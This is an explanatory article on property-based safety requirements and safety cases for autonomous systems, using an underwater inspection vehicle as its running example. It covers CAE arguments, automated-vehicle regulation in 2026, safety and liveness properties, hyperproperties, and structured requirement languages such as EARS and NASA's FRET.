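# Property-based safety requirements and safety arguments for autonomous systems

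## Safety cases and the move from rules to properties

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts in the physical world without moment-to-moment human control. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones and robots that inspect structures on the seabed. Many of these machines contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that recognises objects in camera images. Someone other than the developer, usually a regulator or a customer, has to decide whether the machine is safe enough to use. Under a property-based approach, the developer states what the machine must be or do (keep a safe distance, fail rarely, resist attack) and turns these properties into requirements. The developer then argues from evidence that a machine that meets the requirements is acceptably safe.

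Safety engineers spend more time on hazards than on accidents. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. For example, a car that has drifted across the centre line of an empty road is in a hazardous state, even though it has hit nothing. Engineers need to address that hazard before a lorry approaches.

An underwater inspection vehicle illustrates most of the difficulties on a small scale. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) develops a safety argument for one in simulation. Two of the researchers work at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK defence ministry. The vehicle follows preset way-points without a pilot, recognises and inspects assets such as pipelines, and then docks. A learned component recognises the assets, while the hull, batteries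 and thrusters are conventional engineering.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A case for inspecting pipelines in a sheltered harbour therefore does not carry over to the open North Sea. Dong and colleagues note that safety engineers in Europe have relied on safety cases for decades, and that the UK requires them for nuclear energy. A safety case gives reviewers the reasoning that connects test reports to the conclusion, which the reports alone do not provide.

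A common way to lay out that reasoning is claims, arguments, evidence, or CAE. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of safety-case templates for Dstl, use "claim" for an assertion about a property of the system or one of its parts, "evidence" for the facts relied on, and "argument" for the reasoning that gets from the facts to the assertion. Suppose that the underwater vehicle carries a drop weight, a lump of iron that an electromagnet holds against the hull. When the power goes, the iron falls away and the vehicle floats up. A fragment of its safety case might read:

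- Claim: if the vehicle loses all power, it rises to the surface.
- Argument: the magnet cannot hold the weight without current, and without the weight the vehicle is lighter than the water it displaces.
- Evidence: the weighing record for the hull, and the log of forty pool trials in which engineers cut the power and the vehicle surfaced every time.

The fragment depends on the unstated assumption that a pool is a fair stand-in for the sea. This is a side claim, which justifies a step of the argument rather than the system directly. Part of it is easy to defend, since seawater is denser than fresh water and a vehicle that floats in a pool will float better offshore. But pools have no barnacles, and after six months at sea, marine growth could hold the weight in place even with the magnet off. A stated doubt of this kind is called a defeater, and whoever writes the safety case must answer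 it, for example with an inspection schedule or trials on a vehicle that has spent a season in the sea.

The top claim of a safety case is usually something like "the vehicle is adequately safe". Bloomfield and colleagues point out that no piece of evidence can directly support or refute a claim as vague as that, so the author has to develop it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one. They allow five kinds of step, which came out of a study of real safety cases:

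- Concretion gives a vague term a more precise definition. "Safe" might become "does not strike, snag or settle on anything in the survey area".
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, for instance one each for transit, inspection and docking.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object, as when engineers test a prototype and draw conclusions about the vehicle that goes to sea.
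- Calculation or proof establishes a value, such as the vehicle's buoyancy from its weight and volume.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a fact to the claim that it directly supports, as the trial log does above.

A claim with no support becomes an assumption, and readers of the case should be able to find it and object to it. The other common form is Goal Structuring Notation, which uses different diagrams for the same kind of argument.

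### Why detailed standards fit learned components badly

A drop weight hardly needs its own safety argument. A standard could specify the magnet's holding force, the wiring and the interval between inspections, and an assessor could check the vehicle against it in an afternoon. This is approval by conformance. It takes little effort, the developer knows in advance what will pass, and two assessors will probably agree. It works because engineers have seen many magnets, valves and relays fail and have turned what they learned into rules. Approval still relies on the inference that following the rules makes a vehicle safe, but someone made that inference years ago for similar machines, so the assessor doesn't have to make it again.

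That inference is missing for the component that recognises pipelines. Rules for conventional safety-critical software rely heavily on people having written it line by line, so an assessor can ask which requirement each part of the program serves and whether the tests exercised every branch. The program that runs a neural network is mostly arithmetic, which can be the same whether the network recognises pipelines well or badly. The difference is in the numbers produced by training, often millions of them, and no engineer chose any of them for a reason that an assessor could check. The code could pass every inspection, and the assessor would still not know what the vehicle will do when it meets a pipeline half buried in silt.

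The other problem is a shortage of standards with a track record. Dong and colleagues wrote that engineers often treat systems with learned components as black boxes, that validated standards for these systems are lacking, and that existing safety standards could not be applied to them while revisions were under way. This is now partly out of date for road vehicles. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, an April 2026 paper from the engineering society SAE, treats two established standards as insufficient for the higher levels of automation: ISO 26262, which covers hardware and software failures, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Two newer standards, UL 4600 and ISO 5083, are meant to close the gap.

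UL 4600, though, is built around a safety case. It offers guidance on what the case should cover, but the developer still has to supply the claims and the reasoning. A developer can now conform to a standard for automated driving, but doing so means producing an argument, which is very different from checking a magnet against a table. Neither standard has had the decades of use that made the older rules trustworthy.

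### Stating the property and leaving the means open

Alternatively, the authority can state the properties that the developer must show and let the developer choose how to show them. Bloomfield and colleagues see a growing trend towards this approach wherever the technology or the application is new. Their examples include work for NASA on uncrewed aircraft, property-based methods for the US Federal Aviation Administration, UL 4600 and the British specification PAS 1881, with precedents in the nuclear industry.

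For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues start from four properties of the mission:

- No missed assets: the vehicle recognises every asset that it is there to inspect.
- No collision: it does not run into anything.
- Safe distance: it stays at least a set distance away from the assets.
- Autonomous docking: it gets itself safely into the dock without a pilot.

Nothing in the list refers to a neural network or a camera. A developer could use sonar to keep the safe distance, or switch recognition networks mid-project, without having to change the property. This independence is the main attraction for a technology that changes every year, because a rule about how to build the recogniser would probably be obsolete before anyone had enough experience to trust it.

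The list is harder to use than it looks. A vehicle that docks has to touch the dock, so "no collision" needs either an exception or a definition of a collision. Staying farther from a pipeline makes the vehicle safer, but it also sees less and is more likely to miss assets. Missing an asset is a safety problem as well as an inspection failure, because the vehicle cannot deliberately keep its distance from a pipeline it has failed to recognise. A detailed standard would have settled such questions in advance. With this list, the developer has to settle them and then persuade a reviewer that the answers are reasonable.

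Car makers will soon face the same thing on a much larger scale. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems sets out no fixed test procedures, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary. Manufacturers must instead demonstrate that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In March 2026 a co-chair of the drafting group told the UN's vehicle forum that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Approval authorities that used to compare measurements with limits will have to judge an argument written by the manufacturer seeking approval. That seems a real burden for authorities,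 which may have few people trained to find the weak step in a long chain of claims.

British law takes the same approach. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its makers intended it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally", meaning to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The minister assesses both for particular locations and circumstances, so a vehicle might pass for a motorway and fail for a city centre. The Act leaves the meaning of "acceptably safe" to a separate statement of principles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

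In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft of the principles for comment in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). Members of the public in its workshops had often found the phrase "careful and competent driver" ambiguous, and they described good driving by how a person behaves, seldom by accident statistics. The department took the same approach in its draft, which covers vehicle control, the anticipation and handling of hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users and adaptability to road conditions. The draft also adds principles specific to automated vehicles, such as staying within the limits of the authorisation.

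An examiner can test behaviour of this kind, but the Act is about outcomes. The Department for Transport connects the two by reasoning that if vehicles behave as careful and competent drivers do, automated vehicles as a group will be as safe as those drivers, and the roads will be safer overall. In a safety case, that inference would be a side claim and would need considerable support. A car could drive smoothly and courteously throughout a long test programme and still misinterpret, once in ten million miles, a scene that no human driver would get wrong. The behavioural test would miss the fault, and it would show up in the accident figures only after the cars had been on the road for some time.

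### Who requires a safety case in late 2026

The main international requirement for a safety case for automated road vehicles had not taken effect by early December 2026. The UN vehicle forum approved the new rules in June, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put their entry into force about a month away. Draft Regulation No. 185, the version for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, will take longer. Under the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, a period that runs to the end of January 2027. Once in force it will require, in the Department for Transport's summary, "a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence". A parallel global technical regulation covers countries under a different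 treaty, including the United States. The draft on which the US road-safety regulator NHTSA sought comments, in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), also calls for a valid safety case, but each country must first bring the text into its own law. Within the United States, NHTSA is updating its guidance, which remains voluntary, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the safety case as one possible chapter. The European Union's type-approval rules, as published on EUR-Lex, already require manufacturers to supplement tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks, which is close in substance to a safety case. In Great Britain, the authorisation sections of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* do not mention safety cases. They leave detailed requirements to later regulations, and they did not come into force when the Act became law. In June 2026 the Department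 for Transport had yet to consult on the details of the authorisation process. A British manufacturer is therefore likely to face this requirement first through type approval under the UN regulation.

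## What a property is and how it becomes a requirement

The four mission properties that Dong and colleagues set for the underwater vehicle include "no collision" and "autonomous docking". These differ for a tester because one bump against a pipeline permanently violates the first, whereas a vehicle that has not docked after three hours might still dock in the fourth. Computer scientists defined this difference for programs in the 1970s and 1980s, and their definitions apply to vehicles almost unchanged.

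### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, called a history. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. For the underwater vehicle, a state could be a snapshot, taken every tenth of a second, of its position, speed, battery charge and distance from everything around it. A behavioural property is the set of histories it allows, so "no collision" is the set of all histories in which the hull never touches anything. The vehicle has the property if every history it could produce is in that set.

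A safety property is one whose violations always show up at a definite point, after which nothing can put them right. Write P for the property, h for a history and f for a finite beginning of one. P is a safety property if:

- for every h outside P, some finite beginning f of h has no continuation that belongs to P.

A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, and no finite record can rule that out. P is a liveness property if:

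- every finite beginning f, of any history, has at least one continuation that belongs to P.

"The vehicle eventually docks" is a liveness property. Even a wrecked vehicle has not yet violated it, because the definition allows any continuation, however unlikely. "The vehicle docks within four hours of launch" is a safety property, because a violation is visible in the log as soon as the four hours are up. Deadlines are worth putting in requirements because they make it possible for a test to fail.

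"Safety" has a technical meaning here that has little to do with harm. A rule that the vehicle never transmits in French is a safety property, even though breaking it would hurt nobody. Safety properties alone don't make a machine useful because, as RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties* point out, doing nothing easily fulfils a safety property. A vehicle that never leaves its dock will never hit a pipeline, so the requirements also need something like "no missed assets", which the vehicle can fulfil only by going out to sea.

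Many properties combine safety and liveness, such as "the vehicle keeps its distance until it docks, and it does dock". Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S contain every history whose finite beginnings can all be continued into P. S is a safety property that contains P. Let L contain every history except those that are in S but not in P. The histories in both S and L are then exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning can be continued into P, that continuation is in L. If it can't, all its continuations lie outside S and are therefore in L.

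The split is useful because the two parts need different proofs. To prove the safety part, an engineer looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove the liveness part, the engineer looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the number of waypoints left before the dock.

### Hyperproperties

Suppose a navy loads the vehicle with a secret list of sites to inspect. The vehicle occasionally surfaces and broadcasts a status message that anyone can receive. The navy wants the list never to affect what outsiders can observe. The log of one mission contains the message "battery 62 per cent, no faults". Nobody can tell from the log alone whether this message leaks information about the list, because that depends on what the vehicle would have broadcast with a different list.

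To handle requirements of this kind, Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, treat a system as the set of all its possible histories. A hyperproperty is a set of these sets, one for each system the policy allows. An engineer can check an ordinary property one history at a time, but has to compare histories to check a hyperproperty. One version of the secrecy policy says that if two histories start out the same apart from the secrets, an outsider must see the same thing in both. Two missions that differ only in the list are therefore enough to expose a leak. Such a pair is hard to arrange at sea but fairly easy in a simulator. The engineer has to count where and when the vehicle surfaces as part of what the outsider sees, since this may reveal more than the message does.

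A hyperproperty can also hold for a design and then fail when some of the design's possible histories are removed, which can't happen to an ordinary property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that they must not depend on the secret. A programmer then makes the system always output the secret bit. This only removes histories, so every ordinary property of the design still holds, but the output now reveals the secret. The two-mission version of the policy still holds after such changes, because removing histories can't create a mismatched pair. An engineer who checks a design for confidentiality therefore needs to know which version it satisfies before relying on the result for the finished code.

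### Properties that hold to a degree

The properties described so far either hold or fail. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) defines a quantitative property as one that assigns a value to each history. For example, the value might be the vehicle's closest distance to a pipeline, which could be 2.3 metres on one mission and 4 metres on another. A threshold turns the value into a yes-or-no property, and some of these are easy to test. "The closest approach is at least 2 metres" fails as soon as the distance drops to 1.9 metres, and nothing the vehicle does later can change that.

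Claims about averages are harder to refute. Boker and colleagues give the example of a system's long-run average response time. No finite observation can refute a claim about it, because enough later responses could still move the average to any value. Reliability claims raise a further difficulty because they concern the vehicle rather than any one mission. Clarkson and Schneider note that a bound on the mean response time over all executions is a hyperproperty. "The vehicle collides on fewer than one mission in 10,000" is similar. A collision on the first mission would be strong evidence against this claim but would not strictly refute it.

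Developers need claims of this second kind because "no collision", taken literally, is probably false of every vehicle ever built. Some conceivable sequence of currents, silt and equipment faults would cause a collision. The absolute property is still useful because it defines the event whose probability developers must estimate, using the methods that provide evidence for reliability.

### From an expectation to a well-formed requirement

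A set of infinite histories is a good definition but a poor way to write a contract. The systems engineer Patrice Micouin proposed a compact form for requirements, which Pinquié, Micouin and colleagues (2016), in *Property Model Methodology*, write as:

when C → val(O.P) ∈ D

A requirement has the form "whenever condition C holds, the value of property P of object O must belong to the set D." The condition is optional and can be an operating mode, an event, a delay or a combination of these. The set can be as small as {0, 1} or as large as a range of distances. Assumptions take the same form but concern inputs the developer does not control.

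Micouin (2008), in *Toward a property based requirements theory*, distinguishes a "well-formed" requirement of this type from an expectation, which is roughly what a stakeholder wants before anyone has tied it to a measurable property. In Pinquié and colleagues' design study of an aircraft's landing gear, for example, one goal is to keep the aircraft's structure clear of the ground. The corresponding requirement is that when the aircraft is on the ground and moving more slowly than its take-off rotation speed, its lowest point must be at least 18 centimetres above the ground. A separate requirement protects the tail once the nose lifts. Neither the lowest point nor the 18 centimetres is in the goal, so somebody had to decide that these were adequate. According to Klimis, in *Beyond Spec Conformance*, a formally correct system can still be the wrong system, and checking such decisions against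 what stakeholders expect is still informal and ad hoc.

A statement can also be well formed but false. The landing-gear study sensibly assumes a vertical speed of less than 3 metres per second at touchdown. It also makes the equally well-formed assumption that forward speed is less than 3 metres per second, but the aircraft, an 18-seat turboprop, lands at more than ten times that speed. The number was presumably carried over from the vertical case by mistake.

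What the form does provide is a way to combine and compare requirements. The conjunction of two requirements is a requirement to meet both. One requirement is more stringent than another if it rules out everything that the other rules out, and something else besides. When two requirements share the same condition, object and property, this comes down to comparing their sets:

- "At least 3 metres from the pipeline" is more stringent than "at least 2 metres", because its set of allowed distances is smaller.
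- "At least 2 metres" combined with "at most 3 metres, so that the camera can see" leaves the interval from 2 to 3 metres.
- "At least 4 metres" combined with "at most 3 metres" leaves nothing, and no vehicle can comply.

Micouin calls requirements coupled when changing one makes it conflict with others, as raising the minimum distance from 2 metres to 4 does here. Many pairs of requirements cannot be ordered by stringency. For example, a limit on distance is neither stricter nor laxer than a limit on battery temperature. The requirements form a semilattice, which means that any two have a least stringent requirement that covers both, their conjunction. The conjunction of all the requirements is at the top, and Micouin identifies it with the specification of the system. The same ordering can be used to check requirements on components, which together must be at least as stringent as the system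 requirement they came from.

Engineers have been slow to adopt the idea. In OMG's *Property Based Requirements* (2012), a change request to the body that maintains the modelling language SysML, John Watson of Lockheed Martin objected that the language could hold requirements only as text, which was often ambiguous and hard to use in calculations, and pointed to Micouin's theory as an alternative. The outcome was a modest change in version 1.5, which, according to OMG's *Property Based Requirements Background Information*, lets users define their own types of requirement with values and constraints but leaves the worked examples to an optional appendix. Newer SysML notation is closer to Micouin's form. In sim4edu's *Requirements*, a definition has a subject, conditions to assume and constraints to require. Micouin and Paper (2018), in *Property Modelling Methodology (PMM®)*, describe the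 method's use at Airbus Helicopters, where engineers checked specifications and designs in simulation but had not yet tried the method on physical test rigs.

### The safe-distance requirement

Dong and colleagues require the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from an asset "once an asset is detected and recognised". They leave the number open. With 2 metres as an illustration, their requirement in Micouin's form is:

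when the vehicle has detected and recognised asset A → val(vehicle.distance to A) ∈ [2 m, ∞)

Filling in the slots raises questions that were not obvious from the sentence. The distance could be measured from the camera or from the nearest point of the hull, and the difference matters on a small vehicle with a long frame. The docking cage is one of the six objects for the vehicle to detect in the simulated tank, so the condition needs an exception for docking, as "no collision" does.

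A more serious problem with the condition is that, as worded, a developer could improve the vehicle's record by making its recognition worse. A vehicle that first recognises a pipeline at 1.5 metres violates the requirement at that instant, whatever it does next, but one that drifts up to the same pipeline without ever recognising it does not.

### The world and the machine

The trouble comes from mixing two kinds of statement that Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, keeps apart. A requirement, in his sense, is a condition on the world that the customer wants to be true. A specification describes the machine, and may refer only to events and states that the machine shares with the world, such as a sensor reading or a command to a motor. Facts about the world connect the two. Jackson writes the relationship as:

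E, S ⊢ R

If the world has the properties E and the machine satisfies the specification S, then the requirement R follows without further knowledge of the world.

Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the right floor. The software has no direct access to the car's position, but it can switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears and the car travels 10 inches instead, it stops 1.75 inches too high. The program still satisfies its specification, but the assumption that the car travels 8 inches after the motor stops is no longer true.

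For the underwater vehicle, the machine in this sense is the software. The hull, the thrusters, the water and the pipeline all belong to the world, and the software interacts with them only through sensor data and thruster commands. A learned component is somewhat hard to fit into Jackson's scheme, because he requires that the conditions in a specification depend only on what the machine shares with the world, as "the floor sensor is on" does. Nobody can write down a condition on camera pixels that is true exactly when a pipeline is in view, and there would be little reason to train a network if someone could. A useful statement about the recogniser therefore has to mention the actual pipeline, and evidence for that statement has to come from comparing the recogniser's output with the world.

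### Obstacles that the vehicle does not perceive

Dong and colleagues published a collision property under which the vehicle should "avoid all obstacles perceived without collision" during the full mission. Read literally, this forbids collisions only with obstacles the vehicle perceives, though a charitable reader may take it to forbid every collision. A vehicle with a dead camera perceives no obstacles, so it would satisfy the literal property even if it hit the leg of an oil rig.

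Jackson describes a real case of the same confusion. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was reaching the electromagnet that worked the valve, but operators needed to know whether the valve itself was open. The misleading indicator contributed to the accident.

Dong and colleagues list misclassification as a cause of collisions in their hazard analysis, and their countermeasures include acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and staying farther away when the vehicle is uncertain. But their method uses fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures lead to a system failure, and defines the top event of each tree as the violation of a system-level property. Under the literal wording of the property, hitting an unseen rig is not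 a violation, so the analysis would omit the event that is most important to count.

Developers have a reasonable motive for writing "perceived", since they cannot promise to avoid what no sensor could detect. Bruel, Ebersold and colleagues (2019), in *The role of formalism in system requirements (full version)*, observe that requirements come to resemble specifications as engineers break them down for components. "Avoid perceived obstacles" is a sensible requirement for the path planner, which works from a map that the perception software builds, but not for the vehicle as a whole.

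A better version refers only to the world:

when the vehicle is under way outside the docking zone → val(vehicle.clearance from the nearest solid object) ∈ [0.5 m, ∞)

The condition of the safe-distance requirement should likewise be widened to cover every asset in the survey area, whether or not the vehicle has recognised it.

The developer can no longer meet the collision requirement with a good planner alone. The argument now needs claims that the planner steers around or stops for every obstacle on its map, that real obstacles appear on the map in time, and that the vehicle can stop in the space it has left. Suppose the vehicle travels at 1 metre per second, takes half a second to react and decelerates at 0.25 metres per second squared. It covers 0.5 metres before it starts to brake and 2 metres while braking. With the half-metre clearance, an obstacle has to be on the map by the time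 it is 3 metres away. In water with only 2 metres of visibility, the camera cannot see that far, and the vehicle would have to slow to 0.75 metres per second.

Limits like these belong in the condition or among the assumptions, stated as facts about the world, such as visibility of at least 3 metres and no moving objects. But if the condition includes "when visibility is at least 3 metres", a vehicle that continues at full speed into murky water still satisfies the requirement. A further requirement has to cover low visibility by making the vehicle limit its speed or surface. The vehicle can only measure visibility with a sensor, which may be wrong, so the developer also has to justify relying on the sensor's readings.

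Most of the extra evidence concerns the claim that real obstacles appear on the map in time. Engineers can test the planner by replaying recorded maps and checking the routes. This doesn't show which obstacles the vehicle missed, and neither does the vehicle's log, which has no entry for an object the vehicle never perceived. Engineers need an independent record of what was in the water, for example from objects placed at surveyed positions, an external system that tracks the vehicle, and contact sensors on the hull. The trials also have to cover the silt, lighting and marine growth that the vehicle will meet in use. A simulator provides the true position of every object, but the safety case then needs a side claim that the vehicle misses the same things in simulated water as in the North Sea.

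## Writing requirements in structured English

Requirements usually start out as ordinary sentences, because customers, engineers and regulators can all read them. One of the autopilot requirements that Lockheed Martin published as a challenge for verification tools is that the autopilot switches from its transition state to standby when the pilot is in control. In the NASA slides *Let's speak FRETish*, Mavridou asks whether such sentences apply at every moment when the condition holds or only when it becomes true, and whether the response must be instant or can come within a time limit. The sentence also doesn't specify how long the autopilot must stay in standby. A programmer and a tester can answer these questions differently without either misreading the sentence.

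The requirement "When visibility is poor, the vehicle shall slow down" has the same gaps. On one reading, an underwater vehicle complies even if it brakes at the edge of a silt cloud and speeds up again inside it.

### Five sentence patterns

The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), which Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce introduced in 2009, gives engineers a handful of sentence patterns. Apart from the plainest, each has its own keyword:

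- Always true: "The vehicle shall record its position every second."
- State: "**While** surveying, the vehicle shall stay at least 2 metres from every asset."
- Event: "**When** the operator sends the recall signal, the vehicle shall return to the dock."
- Unwanted event: "**If** the battery falls below 15 per cent, **then** the vehicle shall surface."
- Optional equipment: "**Where** the vehicle has a sonar, the vehicle shall use it to measure distance."

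Engineers can also combine the patterns. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes the five as informal templates that cover most high-level requirements. Using "while" or "when" shows whether a requirement concerns a state or an event, which is useful and takes very little training. But the patterns don't require engineers to state how soon the vehicle must turn for the dock after a recall signal, and a program can't determine from the sentence exactly which missions comply.

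### The fields of FRETish

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is a free, open-source program that accepts only sentences with an exact meaning. Its restricted English, FRETish, borrows from EARS, according to Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*. As the user types, FRET divides the sentence into fields, explains its meaning in words and a diagram, and translates it into temporal logic. The original fields are:

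- **Scope** (optional): the part of the mission in which the requirement applies, such as "in survey mode", "before docking mode" or "while" some condition holds. Without a scope, the requirement applies throughout.
- **Condition** (optional): what triggers the requirement within the scope.
- **Component**: the part of the system that must comply, followed by "shall".
- **Timing** (optional): when the response must hold, relative to the scope and the condition.
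- **Response**: the word "satisfy" and an expression that is true or false at each moment.

FRET treats time as a series of separate timepoints and offers ten timing options. "Always", "never", "eventually" and "at the next timepoint" have their ordinary meanings within the scope. "For 10 seconds" requires the response to hold throughout that period, and "within 10 seconds" requires it to hold at least once during it. "Until" requires the response to hold up to a stopping condition, while "before" requires it to occur before a given condition. "Immediately" means at the same timepoint as the trigger. In *Plenty to FRET About*, a study of a robot that helps people dress, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) caution that a response at the same timepoint does not establish zero delay in the physical machine. "After 10 seconds" is stricter than in ordinary English because it also forbids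 the response during those ten seconds.

FRETish's condition words can mislead anyone who has learned EARS. "When", "if", "where" and "upon" are synonyms that trigger the requirement when the condition becomes true, or at the start of the scope if it is already true. "Where sonar_fitted the vehicle shall immediately satisfy sonar_on" therefore requires the sonar to be on only at the first timepoint of the mission. "Whenever" triggers the requirement at every timepoint where the condition is true.

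### Building the safe-distance requirement

The shortest sentence that FRET accepts has a component and a response:

`The vehicle shall satisfy asset_distance >= 2`

Here `asset_distance` stands for the distance in metres from the hull to the nearest asset. Most people would read the sentence as a ban on coming closer than 2 metres. However, FRET interprets missing timing as "eventually", so the vehicle complies if it is 2 metres away just once, perhaps at launch, and it can then hit the pipeline. Adding the timing gives the intended ban:

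`The vehicle shall always satisfy asset_distance >= 2`

This version also forbids docking. A scope makes the exception:

`While outside_docking_zone the vehicle shall always satisfy asset_distance >= 2`

The remaining field is the condition. Dong and colleagues' requirement applied "once an asset is detected and recognised", which in FRETish could become:

`While outside_docking_zone when asset_recognised the vehicle shall always satisfy asset_distance >= 2`

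The table shows what happens when only the condition word or the timing changes. In every case the vehicle starts far from a single pipeline, stays outside the docking zone, and recognises the pipeline at most once.

| What the vehicle does | when … eventually | when … within 10 seconds | when … immediately | whenever … immediately | when … always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the pipeline at 3 m, then drifts to 1.5 m while still recognising it | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
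| Recognises it at 3 m, loses it in silt, then drifts to 1.5 m | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Recognises it at 1.5 m and takes 30 seconds to back off to 2 m | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Never recognises it and drifts to 1.5 m | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

"When … immediately" checks the distance at the single moment when the vehicle recognises the pipeline. Changing "when" to "whenever" extends the check to every moment the vehicle recognises the pipeline. With "always", the same change would make no difference, because the obligation never ends once it has begun.

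The last row shows the loophole in the original condition, and changing the keyword does not close it. The earlier sentence, which has a scope but no condition, forbids all four behaviours.

The word "always" can also make a requirement too strong. *FRET Tutorial* (Pressburger, 2022) starts from an English requirement that an autopilot maintain altitude whenever the pilot has selected altitude hold. Its first FRETish version is "if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude". Here, "always" after a trigger means "from then on", so the aircraft could never descend again, even after the pilot switched altitude hold off. The second version moves the condition into the response, so that the autopilot shall always satisfy "if altitude_hold_selected then maintain_altitude". The third limits this requirement to cruising mode.

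Mavridou and colleagues have since added an optional probability field, which goes just before the timing, as in "with probability > 0.99 eventually". They considered putting it at the start of the sentence, but this would let a system pass because the condition rarely arises. Suppose a vehicle loses power on one mission in 100 and fails to surface every time. "With probability at least 0.99, if the power fails, the vehicle surfaces" is true of this vehicle, because the power doesn't fail on the other 99 missions. When the probability comes after the condition, it applies only to missions on which the power fails, so the vehicle does not comply.

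### An aircraft engine controller

In *FRETting about Requirements*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) used FRET on the control software for a civil aircraft's turbofan engine. Their industrial partner, United Technologies Research Center in Ireland, supplied 14 requirements in English and 20 outline test cases. The researchers turned each English requirement into one FRETish "parent" and then, over ten months of regular meetings with the partner, added 28 more detailed "children".

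The first English requirement said that under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, the controller must satisfy its control objectives, "e.g." limits on how long the thrust takes to settle, how far it overshoots and how far from the target it ends up. Its parent was short:

`if sensorFaults & trackingPilotCommands Controller shall satisfy controlObjectives`

Each phrase had become a bare true-or-false variable, which made it obvious that nobody had said what it meant. The discussions and the test cases filled in several gaps:

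- "Sensor faults" covered readings too far from their normal value and sensors that returned nothing.
- "Control objectives" meant only the three limits listed, although "e.g." had suggested that there were others.
- "Tracking pilot commands" turned out to be partly a condition and partly a response: the pilot asks for a new thrust, and the engine has to reach it.
- The English gave no start or end. The partner explained that the requirement applies from when the gap between a reference value and the sensor's reading exceeds one bound until it falls below another.

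All 14 parent requirements also lacked a timing field, so FRET interpreted each as "eventually". Taken literally, the one on operating limits such as maximum shaft speed lets the shaft run too fast for an hour if its speed is within limits at some point afterwards. The child requirements use "until" instead, so the response must hold throughout the period.

FRETish could not express everything the engineers wanted to say. It has no way to write "for all sensors", so the researchers wrote `sensorValue(S)` and relied on readers to understand that S stood for each of the four sensors. It also has no way to mark that a variable changes. The detailed version of the requirement above has "observed thrust = V1" in its condition and "observed thrust = V2" in its response, meaning that the thrust should change from V1 to V2. But an "until" response applies from the moment of the trigger, so under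 FRET's rules the thrust would have to equal both values at once, which is impossible if they differ. Farrell and colleagues note that the intended change is not obvious from the requirement and may cause problems when it is translated for other tools.

The partner found the FRETish versions much clearer than the English and said that the tool "forces you to think about the actual meaning". This is good evidence that FRET helps people ask the right questions, but weaker evidence that the resulting sentences are correct, since much of the detail came from conversation and the same small group checked the results.

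Some of the limits have persisted. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) looked back at four projects, including the engine controller. They wrote 121 of 142 requirements for a lung ventilator in FRETish, but found that it lacked "for all" and a natural way to say that a system changes from one mode to another.

### Repetition and refactoring

The 28 detailed engine requirements repeated the same definitions many times. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Refactoring FRETish Requirements* that when the definition of a sensor fault changed during the project, 8 of the requirements needed the same edit. Missing one of these edits would have left the set with two meanings of "sensor fault" and no warning. Changes like this are normal. Sheridan, Becker and colleagues (2025), for example, went through four versions of a requirement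 set for a drone as new information arrived.

Programmers deal with repeated code by refactoring, which means reorganising a program without changing its behaviour. In *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?*, Luckcuck, Farrell and Sheridan (2022) refactored the engine requirements by hand. They moved each repeated definition into its own requirement and replaced the copies with that requirement's name. This reduced about 130 copies to 9 definitions. Twelve of the detailed requirements became redundant, so the set shrank from 42 requirements to 39 even with the 9 additions.

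They then used a separate program to compare the logic of the old and new versions. Of the 30 remaining requirements, excluding definitions, 24 were equivalent to the originals. The other 6 were stricter because each included all three control objectives, while the original had only one. Because the researchers had replaced the detailed expressions with true-or-false variables to make the comparison possible, the check could catch a change in a requirement's structure but not a mistyped limit.

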